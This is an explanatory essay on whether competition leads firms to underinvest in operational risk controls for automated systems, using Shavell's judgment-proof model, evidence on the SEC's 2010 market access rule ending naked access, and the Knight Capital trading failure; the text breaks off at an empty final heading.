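# Do Competitive Firms Underinvest in Operational Risk Controls for Automated Systems?

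## What underinvestment in controls means, and how competition could cause or prevent it

Operational risk is the risk that a firm loses money because its processes, staff or systems fail, or because something outside it goes wrong. This risk is more concentrated when firms let software trade shares, approve loans, drive cars or answer customers, because a fault in a program can repeat thousands of times before anyone notices. Firms reduce the risk with limits, tests, monitoring and off-switches. These safeguards cost money, and many also slow the product down or delay its release. Economic theory does not settle how competition affects them. Competition can give firms a reason to cut safeguards to keep up with faster rivals, but it can also give them a reason to keep safeguards if customers can leave quickly. The evidence comes from stock trading, banking, hospitals, software companies,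 nuclear power, self-driving cars and, most recently, AI developers.

Bank regulators wrote the most widely used definition of operational risk. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk*, a chapter of the international rules on how much capital banks must hold, defines it as the risk of loss from "inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems ...". The definition covers legal risk, such as fines and settlements, but leaves out strategic and reputational risk. Its list of loss types includes hacking, software failure, errors in a model and the misoperation of a system, so it covers losses from a faulty algorithm. Leaving out reputational risk is important because customers who leave after a failure can cost a firm more than the failure did, and the official figure excludes their lost business.

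A hypothetical payments company runs an app that moves customers' money in seconds. The app is an automated system, meaning software that takes consequential actions without a person approving each one. The company's controls are the safeguards that prevent, limit or stop a failure. It might cap the size of a payment, test each new version on copies of old payments, send an alert when outgoing money jumps, and keep a switch that halts everything. The company has to pay engineers to build these controls, the tests delay new features by a couple of weeks, and the checks add a few seconds to each payment. The company has $100 million of capital, which is what its owners can lose. If a faulty update pays $400 million into the wrong accounts, the other $300 million is an external loss, which falls on customers and on the shops and banks they deal with.

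### How much is enough

A firm underinvests in controls when it spends less than the amount that minimises the total cost to everyone affected, including people outside the firm. That total is the cost of the controls plus the losses from failures. The firm's owners would choose a different amount, the one that leaves them richest when they count only the losses that reach them.

A failure does not by itself prove underinvestment, because even ideal spending on controls leaves some risk. A firm can also spend less than its owners would want if managers misjudge the danger or earn bonuses for speed. That is a mistake or a failure of governance, and competition need not be the cause.

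Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, wrote the public's version of the problem as minimising x + p(x)·L, where x is the cost of care, p(x) is the chance of an accident given that care, and L is the harm if the accident happens. A firm in a competitive market does a different sum. It counts only the loss B that it will bear itself. Each dollar of controls may also cost it d dollars of business, because the controls slow the product and some customers go to a faster rival. So the firm picks the x that minimises

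x + d·x + p(x)·B

Suppose that for the payments company p(x) = 0.05·e^(−x/2), with x in millions of dollars a year. With no controls, the company has a 5 per cent chance of the disaster each year, and each extra million removes about 39 per cent of the remaining chance. The company profits from adding controls until the last dollar spent, plus the business that dollar drives away, equals the expected loss it prevents. For this p(x), that happens at x = 2·ln(0.025·B/(1 + d)), with B in millions, or at zero if the formula gives a negative number.

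| What the company counts | B ($ million) | d | Spending chosen ($ million a year) | Chance of failure per year | Cost to everyone ($ million a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole loss | 400 | 0 | 4.6 | 0.5% | 6.6 |
| Its capital only | 100 | 0 | 1.8 | 2% | 9.8 |
| Its capital, plus customers who would leave | 300 | 0 | 4.0 | 0.7% | 6.7 |
| The whole loss, with faster rivals | 400 | 1 | 3.2 | 1% | 7.2 |
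| Its capital only, with faster rivals | 100 | 1 | 0.4 | 4% | 16.4 |

The last column adds control spending to the expected $400 million loss and leaves out business that moves to rivals. When a customer switches, the company loses a profit, the rival gains one, and the customer's payments still go through, so the lost business is a private cost but largely not a social one. If a check makes every payment ten seconds slower, the customers' wait is a social cost and should be counted. But when two products are nearly alike, a trivial delay can move a lot of business, so d can be large even though the delay barely harms customers.

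The $200 million in the third row is also mostly a transfer. It is the future profit the company would lose if its customers left, which economists call franchise value, and rivals would gain much of it. Although society does not bear most of this loss, the risk of it pushes the company's spending on controls close to the right level in this case. If the company had $500 million of future profit at risk on top of its capital, it would spend about $5.4 million, more than the losses to society justify.

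Competition therefore affects several terms in the formula at once. It makes it easier for customers to leave, which raises B if they learn of the failure. It also reduces the profits a firm would lose if they left, which lowers B, and theories linking bank competition to risk rely largely on that effect. Where controls slow the product, competition raises d. The net result depends on the market, so anyone who says that competition must erode safety, or must protect it, is assuming a value for one of these terms.

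### The judgment-proof problem

The drop from $4.6 million to $1.8 million comes from limited liability, the legal rule that a company's owners can lose no more than they have invested, and not from competition. Lawyers call a party "judgment proof" when it cannot pay the damages a court awards against it. Shavell argues that such a party treats any liability above its assets as if it equalled its assets, so someone with $30,000 regards a $100,000 liability the same way as a $30,000 one. He gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million of assets and a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of harm. The utility may spend too little on safety at the plant, and it may also build a plant that it should not build.

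Shavell proves that under strict liability, where a firm pays whenever it causes harm, parties with very few assets take no care, and beyond that point care rises with assets. The payments company follows the same pattern and would spend nothing on controls if it had less than $40 million at stake and no faster rivals.

A negligence rule, under which the firm pays only if its care fell short of a required standard, does better than strict liability. If the standard is set at the efficient $4.6 million, a company with $100 million at stake will still fall short of it, because spending $1.8 million and carrying an expected liability of $2 million costs less in total than complying. But a company with more than about $147 million at stake will meet the standard in full, whereas under strict liability a company with $147 million at stake would spend only $2.6 million. The difference arises because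 compliance removes liability entirely under a negligence rule, while extra care under strict liability only makes liability less likely. This all depends on a court being able to tell afterwards what the firm's controls were, which is difficult for software that changes every week.

Compulsory insurance is a possible remedy because the premium makes the firm pay for the whole loss. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that it tends to improve care when insurers can observe care and to reduce it when they cannot. In an example from the earlier paper, a utility worth $200 million must buy a $1 billion policy. If the insurer cannot see how well the utility trains its operators, the utility has no financial reason to train them. Without the policy, it would at least have had its own $200 million to protect. Requiring a minimum level of assets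 avoids this problem but excludes small firms that would have been willing to pay for the expected harm they cause. How well direct safety regulation works depends on how well the regulator knows what to require.

The whole argument has a theoretical exception. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* notes that a judgment-proof party can take too much care under certain conditions, and argues that this can never happen where care reduces the size of the harm but not its probability. Excess care can arise because money spent on controls is money that victims can no longer collect, so victims in effect pay part of the bill. For the payments company the effect is negligible, because with a 2 per cent chance of failure, a dollar of controls costs the owners about 98 cents.

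### Four questions to ask of any market

The model leaves four things to find out about a real case.

- Who bears the loss? The further B falls below the total harm, the weaker the controls, with or without competition.
- Can buyers see the control? If they can check it before they buy, good controls attract business and d turns negative. Were each dollar of visible controls to win the payments company 75 cents of extra business, it would spend the efficient $4.6 million with only its $100 million of capital at stake. If buyers learn about controls only from a public failure, competition works through B, and late.
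- Does the control slow the product? An alert that runs in the background leaves d near zero. A check that every order must pass, or a test that delays a launch, does not.
- Must rivals have it too? A common rule, meaning a control that every competitor must adopt, brings d back to zero because nobody gains by going without.

If a common rule only removes the rivals' advantage, the company with only its capital at stake raises its spending from $0.4 million to only $1.8 million. Reaching $4.6 million requires either that the rule set the level of spending or that some other measure make the company count the loss beyond its capital.

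### Measuring competition

Testing any of this requires a measure of competition, and the available measures give conflicting results. The most common is concentration. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI, is the sum of the squared percentage market shares of all firms in a market. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024) gives the example of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 per cent, for an HHI of 2,600. The index ranges from near zero in a market with many small firms to 10,000 in a monopoly, and American antitrust agencies generally consider a market above 1,800 highly concentrated.

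The Lerner index is meant to measure market power directly, as a firm's ability to keep its price above its cost. It equals price minus marginal cost (the cost of one more unit), divided by price. In a textbook model where firms sell an identical good and compete by choosing how much to produce, the average Lerner index equals the HHI, with shares written as fractions, divided by the elasticity of demand (how strongly purchases respond to price). For example, an HHI of 2,600 becomes 0.26, and if a 1 per cent price rise cuts purchases by 2 per cent, the average margin is 13 per cent of the price.

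In other models, stronger competition raises concentration. In one from Syverson's (2019) *Macroeconomics and Market Power*, customers become more willing to switch between similar products, so high-cost firms lose sales to low-cost ones. Margins fall as competition grows, but the surviving firms are larger and the market is more concentrated. Syverson concludes that concentration is a result of competition and cannot be used to measure its strength. Without more information, a researcher cannot tell whether a higher HHI means more competition or less. Measured concentration also depends on how the market is defined. A restaurant chain that opens branches in many towns raises national concentration while giving diners in each town more choice.

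This is a practical problem in banking, where much of the research on operational losses has been done. *Cross-Country Comparisons of Competition and Pricing Power in European Banking*, by Carbó, Humphrey and colleagues, compares five measures of competition for 1,912 banks in 14 European countries from 1995 to 2001. The measures are the HHI, the Lerner index, the interest margin, the return on assets, and a statistic for how far banks pass cost changes on to customers. They roughly agreed that Luxembourg was among the most competitive countries and Denmark and Greece among the least, but they agreed poorly on the countries in between. No pair of measures shared more than 37 per cent of its variation. Over time, interest margins fell in 13 of the 14 countries, which suggests growing competition, while each of the other four measures pointed to less competition in six to eight of them. *Assessing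 bank competition for consumer loans* (Bolt and Humphrey, 2015) reports a similar result for the United States, where only half of the measures compared identified the banks with the highest loan prices.

Carbó and colleagues trace part of the conflict to costs. Cash machines and electronic payments made European banks cheaper to run, and when a bank's costs fall faster than its prices, its Lerner index rises even if competition has not changed. Controls are also a cost, so a bank that cuts its checking staff may appear to have gained market power. A careless researcher would then conclude that market power goes with weak controls.

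A third approach studies a change in the law that let new competitors in, instead of using an index. The date of the change is known, but the law may have affected more than competition. Between 1996 and 1999, for example, the United States gradually lifted limits on banks' business outside banking. *Business Complexity and Risk Management*, by Chernobai, Ozdagli and Wang, uses those years to study what happens when banks become more complex. The same reform could also be treated as a shock to competition, and researchers could not tell from loss records alone whether complexity or competition caused a change in losses.

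### Telling cause from coincidence

Firms in competitive markets differ from firms in sheltered ones in many ways besides competition, so comparing the two groups is not enough. Researchers look instead for a natural experiment, an outside event that changes competition or controls for some firms and not for others. They usually analyse it with a method called difference-in-differences. The Nobel Prize's *Natural experiments help answer important questions* (2021) describes the best-known case. New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour in the early 1990s, and neighbouring Pennsylvania did not. David Card and Alan Krueger compared the changes in fast-food employment on the two sides of the border, so that anything affecting both sides, such as the state of the economy, cancelled out. They found no effect on the number of jobs.

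To apply this arithmetic to controls, suppose failures rise from 10 to 16 a year per hundred firms in states that opened their markets, and from 10 to 13 in states that did not. The estimated effect of opening is three failures a year per hundred firms, because three of the six additional failures would have happened anyway.

That last step assumes parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the law. Nobody can observe this. The checklist in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) advises researchers who doubt the assumption to plot how the groups moved before the event, check whether their test could have detected a worrying gap, and report how large a violation would overturn the result. *Selection and parallel trends* (Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich, 2022) shows that the assumption's plausibility depends on how the affected group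 came to be affected. If legislators tend to act after an unusually bad year, failures will probably fall back even if the law has no effect, and the estimate will wrongly count that fall as an effect of the law.

Instrumental variables suit cases where firms or people partly choose their own exposure. The method needs a nearly random factor that changes the suspected cause and affects the outcome only through that cause. Angrist and Krueger used birth dates to study schooling. American children born early in the year reach the legal leaving age after less time in school, so on average they get slightly less education, for reasons unrelated to talent. Dividing the birth date's effect on earnings by its effect on schooling gives the return to an extra year of school, which was 9 per cent, against 7 per cent in a plain comparison. According to the Nobel Prize account, this estimate applies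 only to people whose schooling was changed by their birth date. Similarly, a study that uses a legal change as its instrument measures the effect on firms which that law exposed to new rivals. Firms that faced fierce competition all along may behave differently.

### Why recorded losses are a poor stand-in for control spending

Firms rarely publish what they spend on controls, so researchers mostly count failures. The records of those failures lack data needed to test for underinvestment. Under the rules of the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a bank's loss data start at €20,000 per event, and national supervisors may raise that to €100,000 for larger banks. The data cover only the bank's own losses, net of insurance and other recoveries, so they leave out harm that customers bear. They also exclude what the bank spends on upgrades after a loss, which is the spending researchers want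 to measure.

Public databases have a different weakness. The number of losses they record depends on how often failures become public as well as how often they occur, and large losses are harder to hide. Chernobai, Jorion and Yu (2008), in *The Determinants of Operational Losses*, analysed 1,159 publicly reported losses at 157 American financial firms between 1980 and 2003. They found that the events were overwhelmingly disclosed by regulators, courts and customers, which eases the concern somewhat because the firms had little say in disclosure. They also found more frequent losses at firms with more debt relative to their own capital. They did not observe spending on controls, but they call this pattern consistent with financially constrained firms devoting too little to internal control, as the judgment-proof argument predicts.

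Losses are also discovered late, on average about four years after the event began in the bank holding company data that Chernobai, Ozdagli and Wang used. A study of whether losses jump in the two years after a market opens may therefore be picking up the effects of decisions made before it opened.

Serious failures are also rare, even at careless firms. The payments company that spends $0.4 million a year, less than a tenth of the efficient amount, still has about a two-in-three chance of avoiding the disaster for a decade.

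## Unchecked market access in US stock trading and the rule that ended it

Around 2010, the fastest traders in the US stock market measured delays in millionths of a second, and every safety check on an order added to the delay. Some brokers let their customers skip the checks. In 2011 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) made the checks compulsory for all brokers. Researchers can therefore compare the market before and after the rule, but nobody counted the errors the SEC wanted to prevent.

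### From the trading firm to the exchange

A US stock exchange admits only registered brokers as members. Other firms, such as hedge funds, trade there by sending orders under a broker's identifier, and the broker is legally responsible for all of them. An order normally travels from the trading firm's server through the broker's system to the exchange's matching engine, the computer that pairs buy and sell orders.

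Trading firms, brokers and exchanges can all run pre-trade checks, which are automatic tests of an order against limits before it reaches the matching engine. A check might reject an order that is too large, is priced far from the market, or would take the customer past a credit limit. *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012), a short paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, lists the options. A trading firm can set limits on its own server. A broker can make customers connect through a server it controls, log in to the customer's server to see whether limits are in place, or set limits on the exchange's computers if the exchange offers that. An exchange can also test every order itself. Exchanges send brokers a record of each trade afterward, but while some sent it within microseconds, others sent it at the end of the day, which is too late to stop a runaway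 program.

Latency is the delay between sending an order and having it processed. Distance alone adds about 1 millisecond (a thousandth of a second) per 100 miles, according to the Chicago Fed's *Controlling Risk in a Lightning-Speed Trading Environment* (2010), so trading firms rented space for their servers next to the matching engine. The broker's system could add more delay than distance did. The research firm Aite estimated that a typical connection through a broker averaged 4 to 8 milliseconds, according to WatersTechnology's *Aite: Naked Access Ready for Reform*. That is equivalent to 400 to 800 miles of distance, though the broker's checks accounted for only part of the delay.

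Checks at an exchange slow every order there equally, so they put no trader on that exchange at a speed disadvantage to another. But they don't apply to orders sent elsewhere. By 2010 about 50 alternative venues also traded American shares, and an exchange with slow checks risked losing orders to them.

### Why microseconds were worth money

Suppose a firm offers to sell a share at $20.00 and news then raises its value to $20.02. The firm will try to withdraw its offer before other firms can buy. Whoever is first gains or saves two cents a share, and the second gets nothing. Markets Media's *Sharks in the Dark* (2023), a summary of research published by the Bank for International Settlements, calls this kind of race "latency arbitrage" and warns that it can make markets harder to trade in.

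A firm wins such a race by being faster than the others, so the order of finish would stay the same if every firm became 200 microseconds slower. A firm that slowed by that much alone would lose races it used to win. In the cost model of the previous section, d (the business lost per dollar of controls) can therefore be very large.

These races also involved much of the market. The research firm TABB Group estimated that algorithms handled 30 per cent of US share trading in 2005 and about 70 per cent in 2009, and that only 2 per cent of the 20,000 US trading firms did this trading. A broker that won a few of those firms as customers gained a very large volume of orders.

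### Naked access

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), which adopted the new rule, defines several ways that brokers let customers reach an exchange. Under direct market access, a customer's orders pass through the broker's system before reaching the exchange. Under sponsored access, they bypass that system but still carry the broker's identifier. Sponsored access without pre-trade checks was known as "unfiltered" or "naked" access. A broker that offered it could be unaware of what its customer was trading and unable to stop it. Some brokers relied only on the customer's assurance that suitable controls existed.

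Customers liked sponsored access for its speed, as well as its lower fees and the better chance of keeping their strategies secret. Brokers liked the trading volume it brought them. Small brokers also liked it because pooling orders with others earned them the discounts that exchanges gave to heavy traders.

The SEC cited an estimate that naked access accounted for 38 per cent of daily US share volume. It also believed that most brokers with market access already had some pre-trade controls. If both are right, a minority of brokers probably handled the unchecked volume and had attracted the heaviest traders, as one would expect if customers were choosing brokers for speed.

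Other brokers had refused to offer naked access because of the risk. The SEC warned that without a rule they "could be compelled by competitive and economic pressures" to offer it. The SEC was making a forecast to support its own rule, and it named no broker that had changed its mind. *How Do Exchanges Control the Risks of High Speed Trading?*, a Chicago Fed paper (Clark and Ranjan, 2011), provides some support for the forecast. Technology suppliers told the bank's researchers that some clearing brokers, the firms that guarantee their customers' trades, might set no limits for customers with direct access "in the race to get more business".

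The potential losses were large compared with many brokers' capital. The SEC gave an example in which a faulty algorithm sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If two minutes pass before anyone notices, it has sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. The broker must honour any that trade. If it cannot, the clearing house, which stands behind every trade, draws on a pool of money that its other members paid into. Some of the harm also reaches people with no connection to the broker. In 2007 a trader at Credit Suisse changed the settings of an algorithm, which then sent 600,000 messages to the New York Stock Exchange in 20 minutes and badly slowed the exchange for everyone else.

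The futures broker MF Global lost $141.5 million to a rogue trader in February 2008, after removing trading limits from its system to make it faster. In 2003, a US trading firm went bust in 16 seconds when an employee who had nothing to do with algorithms switched one on. The firm took 47 minutes to realise this and call its clearing bank, which was also unaware of it. These cases show how quickly an automated system can exhaust a firm's capital, but they are few and were chosen because they went badly, and only MF Global's involves removing a control for speed.

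### What trading firms and exchanges told the Chicago Fed

The best evidence on motives comes from more than 30 interviews that Chicago Fed staff held with trading firms, brokers, exchanges, clearing houses and technology suppliers. Most of the trading firms that built their own systems said they ran fewer pre-trade checks on some strategies to reduce latency. Some brokers advertised how quickly they could check an order. Others relied solely on the exchange's checks.

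That reliance was risky because the exchanges' checks had gaps. Clark and Ranjan compared five exchanges. All five capped order size and the number of messages a firm could send in a given time, though some sold extra message capacity. Four accepted only orders within a set price range, and the fifth had something similar. But only one had credit limits, and only one offered limits on a firm's total position during the day, and those were optional. One exchange let market makers (firms that continuously quote prices to buy and sell) choose their own limits, and its staff said most chose levels that gave no protection.

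Credit limits were rare partly because of competition between exchanges, though not because it led anyone to cut corners. The same share trades on many exchanges, so a firm that has sold heavily on one may have bought just as heavily on another. One member of an exchange's staff asked, "If a trading firm sold $1 trillion on my exchange, how do I know" it did not buy as much elsewhere? Some futures products trade almost entirely on one exchange, so the staff there can see most of the trading in them. Splitting a market among rivals can therefore weaken a control by scattering the information needed to apply it, even when every firm wants the control to work.

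Two-thirds of the proprietary trading firms (firms that trade with their own money), two of the four clearing brokers and every exchange had experienced at least one errant algorithm. A few trading firms said they launched new strategies within minutes by tweaking old code. One firm had two runaway algorithms, the second caused by a bug introduced while fixing the first.

These counts cannot show how often things went wrong, because the industry had no standard definition of an out-of-control algorithm. The exchanges' answers ranged from "extremely infrequently" to daily, but the daily answer covered both runaway algorithms and plainly mistaken trades in rarely traded options. One exchange could detect a runaway algorithm only if it moved the price sharply, so it would miss one that slowly built up a position.

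The interviews provide more direct evidence that competition weakens controls than is available for most other markets. The firms themselves named latency as their reason for running fewer checks, and they had little to gain by inventing it. However, the interviews do not show that the firms ran too few checks. A firm may sensibly drop a slow check from a strategy that only ever trades small amounts, and the interviewers had no figures on losses or spending to judge whether the remaining checks were adequate. The sample was also small and included no comparison group of firms under less pressure for speed.

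People at every level of the chain told the researchers that they wanted regulators to set best practice and check that firms followed it. Firms could adopt such practices voluntarily, but a common rule would spare them from losing orders to faster rivals. Less flattering explanations are that an official standard gives a firm a defense after a failure, and that a firm with strong controls may want its rivals to bear the same cost. Some exchange staff feared that traders would avoid such rules by moving to exchanges abroad with looser controls, particularly in Asia. One non-US exchange complained that competition between European clearing houses was already lowering standards of risk management.

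### Rule 15c3-5

The SEC proposed Rule 15c3-5, usually called the market access rule, in January 2010 and adopted it on 3 November. It covers every broker with access to an exchange or alternative venue, whether the broker trades for customers or for itself. The SEC estimated that the rule would apply to about 1,375 brokers.

Each broker must have controls "reasonably designed" to do the following before an order reaches the market:

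- block orders that would exceed a credit or capital threshold set in advance;
- block orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier ones;
- block orders that break rules applying before entry, or that involve securities the broker or customer may not trade;
- keep unauthorised people off the trading system.

The broker's surveillance staff must also receive reports of trades immediately after they happen. The controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", with narrow exceptions for customers that are themselves registered brokers, so the broker can no longer rely on a customer's promise. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them. Naked access became illegal because checks must take place before the trade. The SEC set no thresholds and said that a broker serving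 ordinary savers could reasonably have different controls from one serving high-frequency traders.

The SEC estimated that the rule would cost each broker an average of about $82,000 a year on a continuing basis, and that building a system from scratch would cost around $270,000. Firms that commented on the proposal gave much higher figures, from $500,000 to more than $2 million a year. Even those figures look affordable for a broker handling a large share of the market's orders, which suggests that brokers left out checks more because they feared losing fast customers than because of the cost of building them.

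The rule took effect on 14 January 2011, and brokers had to comply by 14 July. Shortly before the July deadline, the SEC gave them until 30 November to meet the credit and capital threshold requirements and all requirements for bonds. According to its notice in the Federal Register (2011), it did so in response to letters from three industry groups, which said that many brokers lacked the required type of credit control and that firms trading bonds had generally not used pre-trade controls of this kind at all. Only months earlier, the SEC had described most brokers as close to full compliance. The groups wanted a delay and so had reason to stress the difficulty, but their letters suggest that missing controls were more widespread than the SEC had thought.

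### What happened when the last checks came in

The deadline of 30 November 2011 gave researchers a date to study. Chakrabarty, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Unfiltered market access and liquidity*, compared trading before and after it. Their sample contained 120 stocks (40 large, 40 medium and 40 small) from October 2011 to January 2012, or 9,600 stock-days. For each outcome they estimated an equation of this form:

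outcome = the stock's usual level + a time trend + β × (1 after the deadline, 0 before) + controls

The controls were mostly the stock's price, volatility and turnover. The coefficient β measures how far the outcome jumped at the deadline, beyond what the trend and controls would predict. The main results follow, with figures from the study's *Internet Appendix to “Unfiltered Market Access and Liquidity”*.

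| Outcome | Average | Change after the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Trades that hit a new quote 100 to 200 microseconds after it appeared | – | down 2.1 percentage points |
| Trades that took more than 900 microseconds to do so | – | up 2.5 percentage points |
| Number of quotes | – | down about 24% |
| Number of trades | – | down about 15% |
| Effective spread (% of share price) | 0.067 | down 0.004 |
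| Price impact after one second (% of share price) | 0.028 | down 0.004 |
| Realised spread after one second (% of share price) | 0.039 | no clear change |

The top two rows show orders arriving later, as they would if they had to pass a new check. Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude from the loss of activity that some speed-dependent strategies had left the market. The data are totals for each stock, so they do not show which firms stopped trading.

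The last three rows measure trading costs. The effective spread is what a trader pays to trade immediately, measured as the gap between the price the trader gets and the midpoint of the best buying and selling quotes. Part of it, the price impact, covers the losses of the firm that posted the quote when the price then moves against it, as in the example of the $20.00 offer. The firm keeps the rest, called the realised spread.

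After the deadline, quoting firms lost less to faster traders. They also updated their Nasdaq quotes sooner after a trade on another exchange. The checks presumably slowed quoting firms less than they slowed the firms racing to trade against their quotes, because withdrawing an offer uses up no credit. Since quoting firms compete with one another, they passed on the whole saving, and the effective spread fell by about 6 per cent. On a $10,000 order that costs about $6.70 to execute, the saving is around 40 cents.

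All American brokers faced the same deadline, so the study has no unaffected American brokers to compare them with. Anything else that changed in December 2011 could explain the result. Daily price swings became smaller in those months, for instance, and calm markets tend to be cheap to trade in. Chakrabarty and colleagues ran several tests for other explanations. The result stayed the same when they controlled for the VIX, an index of expected market volatility, instead of each stock's own volatility. They also repeated the analysis with a false deadline of 30 November 2012 and found no significant jump in price impact, so the change was not a regular year-end effect.

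The study also compared the medium and small American stocks with 80 Canadian stocks, matched by size, that did not trade in the United States. This difference-in-differences comparison treats the Canadian stocks as the unaffected group. Trades fell by about 16 per cent in the American stocks relative to the Canadian ones. A rough measure of the spread, calculated from each day's highest and lowest prices, fell by 0.26 percentage points in the American group and 0.09 in the Canadian group, so about a third of the American fall may have come from conditions that both countries shared. The study could not make this comparison for large stocks because Canada has too few companies of that size.

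It is unclear why price impact did not fall in July 2011, when the checks for mistaken orders became compulsory and naked access formally ended. Most brokers may already have been running those checks, or the checks may take too little time to matter. The industry groups had singled out credit thresholds, not these checks, as the control that many brokers lacked. The measured benefit should therefore be attributed to the credit and capital checks rather than to the rule as a whole.

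The study is strong evidence that a common rule can add a control, and with it a delay, without making the market worse for most of its users. In this case the delay helped them. The extra speed of naked access had let some firms profit at the expense of others, who recovered the money from everyone else through wider spreads, so naked access was causing an external loss even on days when no algorithm malfunctioned. By contrast, when the payments company in the previous section added checks, the wait was a small loss to society. The delay from a common rule is unlikely to bring a similar benefit in markets where customers value speed for its own sake.

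Neither the study nor the interviews show whether the rule reduced errors, because the Chicago Fed asked about failures at one point in time and Chakrabarty and colleagues measured trading costs. Exchanges keep records of the trades they cancel as mistakes, but in 2011 each had its own policy on which trades to cancel, and some preferred to adjust the price and let the trade stand. Without a count of errors before and after the rule, nobody can calculate how much harm the missing checks were causing, or therefore whether brokers had been underinvesting in the strict sense. The evidence for underinvestment is the motive that firms described, the size of the losses a broker could pass on to others, and the finding that adding the checks lowered other traders' costs.

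### Did the rule favour brokers?

Some traders objected that the rule would favour brokers. In *Market Access Rule Debated*, Flanagan (2011) reported that Adam Afshar, the head of a computerised investment firm, thought it could split the market into fast brokers and slower customers. A broker trading for itself has to run the same types of check as one acting for customers. But it can build them into its own trading system and tune them for its own strategies, while a customer has to send its orders through a system that somebody else designed and controls.

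The SEC accepted much of this. It acknowledged that the added latency might make some small firms' strategies unworkable, that small brokers might merge or leave, and that trading costs could rise as a result, but it judged that the rule was worth these effects. One commenter expected some algorithmic trading firms to register as brokers to keep their speed, and the SEC declined to predict whether the number of brokers would rise or fall overall.

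Trading costs fell, rather than rising as feared, over the four months that Chakrabarty and colleagues studied. Their results do not settle Afshar's complaint, because average costs can fall while one group of traders loses out to another. If small brokers did leave, the market would have become more concentrated as its controls improved. A researcher comparing the two could easily conclude that concentration had made brokers safer, when the rule had caused both.

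### Compliance fifteen years later

Failures continued after the rule took effect. Knight Capital, the first firm the SEC penalised under it, lost $440 million in 45 minutes in August 2012. Compliance is still not routine. *Market Access Rule*, in the 2026 edition of the annual report on examination findings by the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American brokers, describes firms that set unreasonable limits for their business or could not show why their limits were reasonable. Some raised a customer's limit during the day without requiring approval. Others exempted whole types of order from their price checks, or used an exchange's or supplier's tools without understanding how they worked. Some kept no record of what they had examined in their annual review.

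Many of these problems are old. FINRA's 2024 report lists nearly the same ones, and in 2022 FINRA noted that some firms trading bonds were not sure what their own thresholds were. FINRA does not report how many firms were involved, so it is impossible to tell whether the problems are widespread or confined to a few brokers, or whether they are becoming less common.

Before 2011 a broker could have no checks at all, but the brokers that FINRA now criticises mostly have checks with limits too loose to catch much, like the limits that gave some market makers no protection in 2011. The speed race does not explain loose limits very well, because comparing an order with a limit of $1 billion takes as long as comparing it with a limit of $1 million. But a tight limit sometimes blocks a genuine order and annoys the customer, who may move to a broker with looser limits. The rule requires every broker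 to set a limit but leaves the level to the broker's judgement, so brokers can still compete by offering looser limits.

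## Two trading failures: Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022

On 1 August 2012, eight months after the market access rule came fully into force, the brokerage firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Ten years later, a trader in Citigroup's London office meant to sell $58 million of shares and created an order for $444 billion. Regulators' unusually detailed accounts of both failures show which controls were missing and give some evidence on whether competition was the reason.

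### How Knight's old code came back

Knight was a market maker that handled about 10 per cent of all trading in US-listed shares. Other brokers sent it their customers' orders, and a router called SMARS split each "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. The fullest account of what went wrong is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying its findings.

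The fault was in a feature called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg sent child orders until a counter showed that the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to a different part of the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, Power Peg would keep sending child orders without limit if anything switched it on.

In 2012 Knight's programmers wrote code for the Retail Liquidity Program, a New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) scheme for small investors' orders that was due to launch on 1 August. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched Power Peg on. On 27 July technicians began copying the new code onto the eight SMARS servers in stages, but one technician missed a server. Knight did not require a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed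 the mistake.

Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market open at 9:30 on 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not usually read them.

When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused flag started Power Peg. Over the next 45 minutes, 212 customer orders set off more than 4 million trades, totalling 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up holding $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and owing $3.15 billion of others it had sold short. In 37 stocks, its trades made up more than half the volume and prices moved by over 10 per cent.

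Several controls could have cut this short, but each had a gap:

- Knight capped how far an order's price could be from the market price, but the cap did not cover orders that arrived before the opening, as these 212 had.
- The unwanted shares went into an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked the limit to anything that could stop orders.
- The main risk monitor showed positions only after the trades had happened. It did not display the limits or send alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the positions growing at the opening but could not quickly tell where they came from.
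- Knight had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system from the market. Its engineers looked for the fault while the router kept trading, and at one point they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers. This set off Power Peg on those servers too.

Knight already used some of these controls elsewhere in the company. One trading group had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies when losses passed a limit, and other groups had written procedures for releasing code. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk used leftover test data to quote real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system but did not consider whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. When staff reviewed compliance with the market access rule, they listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but again did not consider what would happen if SMARS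 malfunctioned.

The race for speed described in the previous section explains little of Knight's failure. Checking each child order as it left SMARS might have added some latency, but a second check of the eight servers, reading the emails, or linking the account limit to an off-switch would have added none. If the second server check had cost $1,000 in staff time per release, it would have paid for itself by preventing one such loss in 460,000 releases.

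### Did the launch date cause it?

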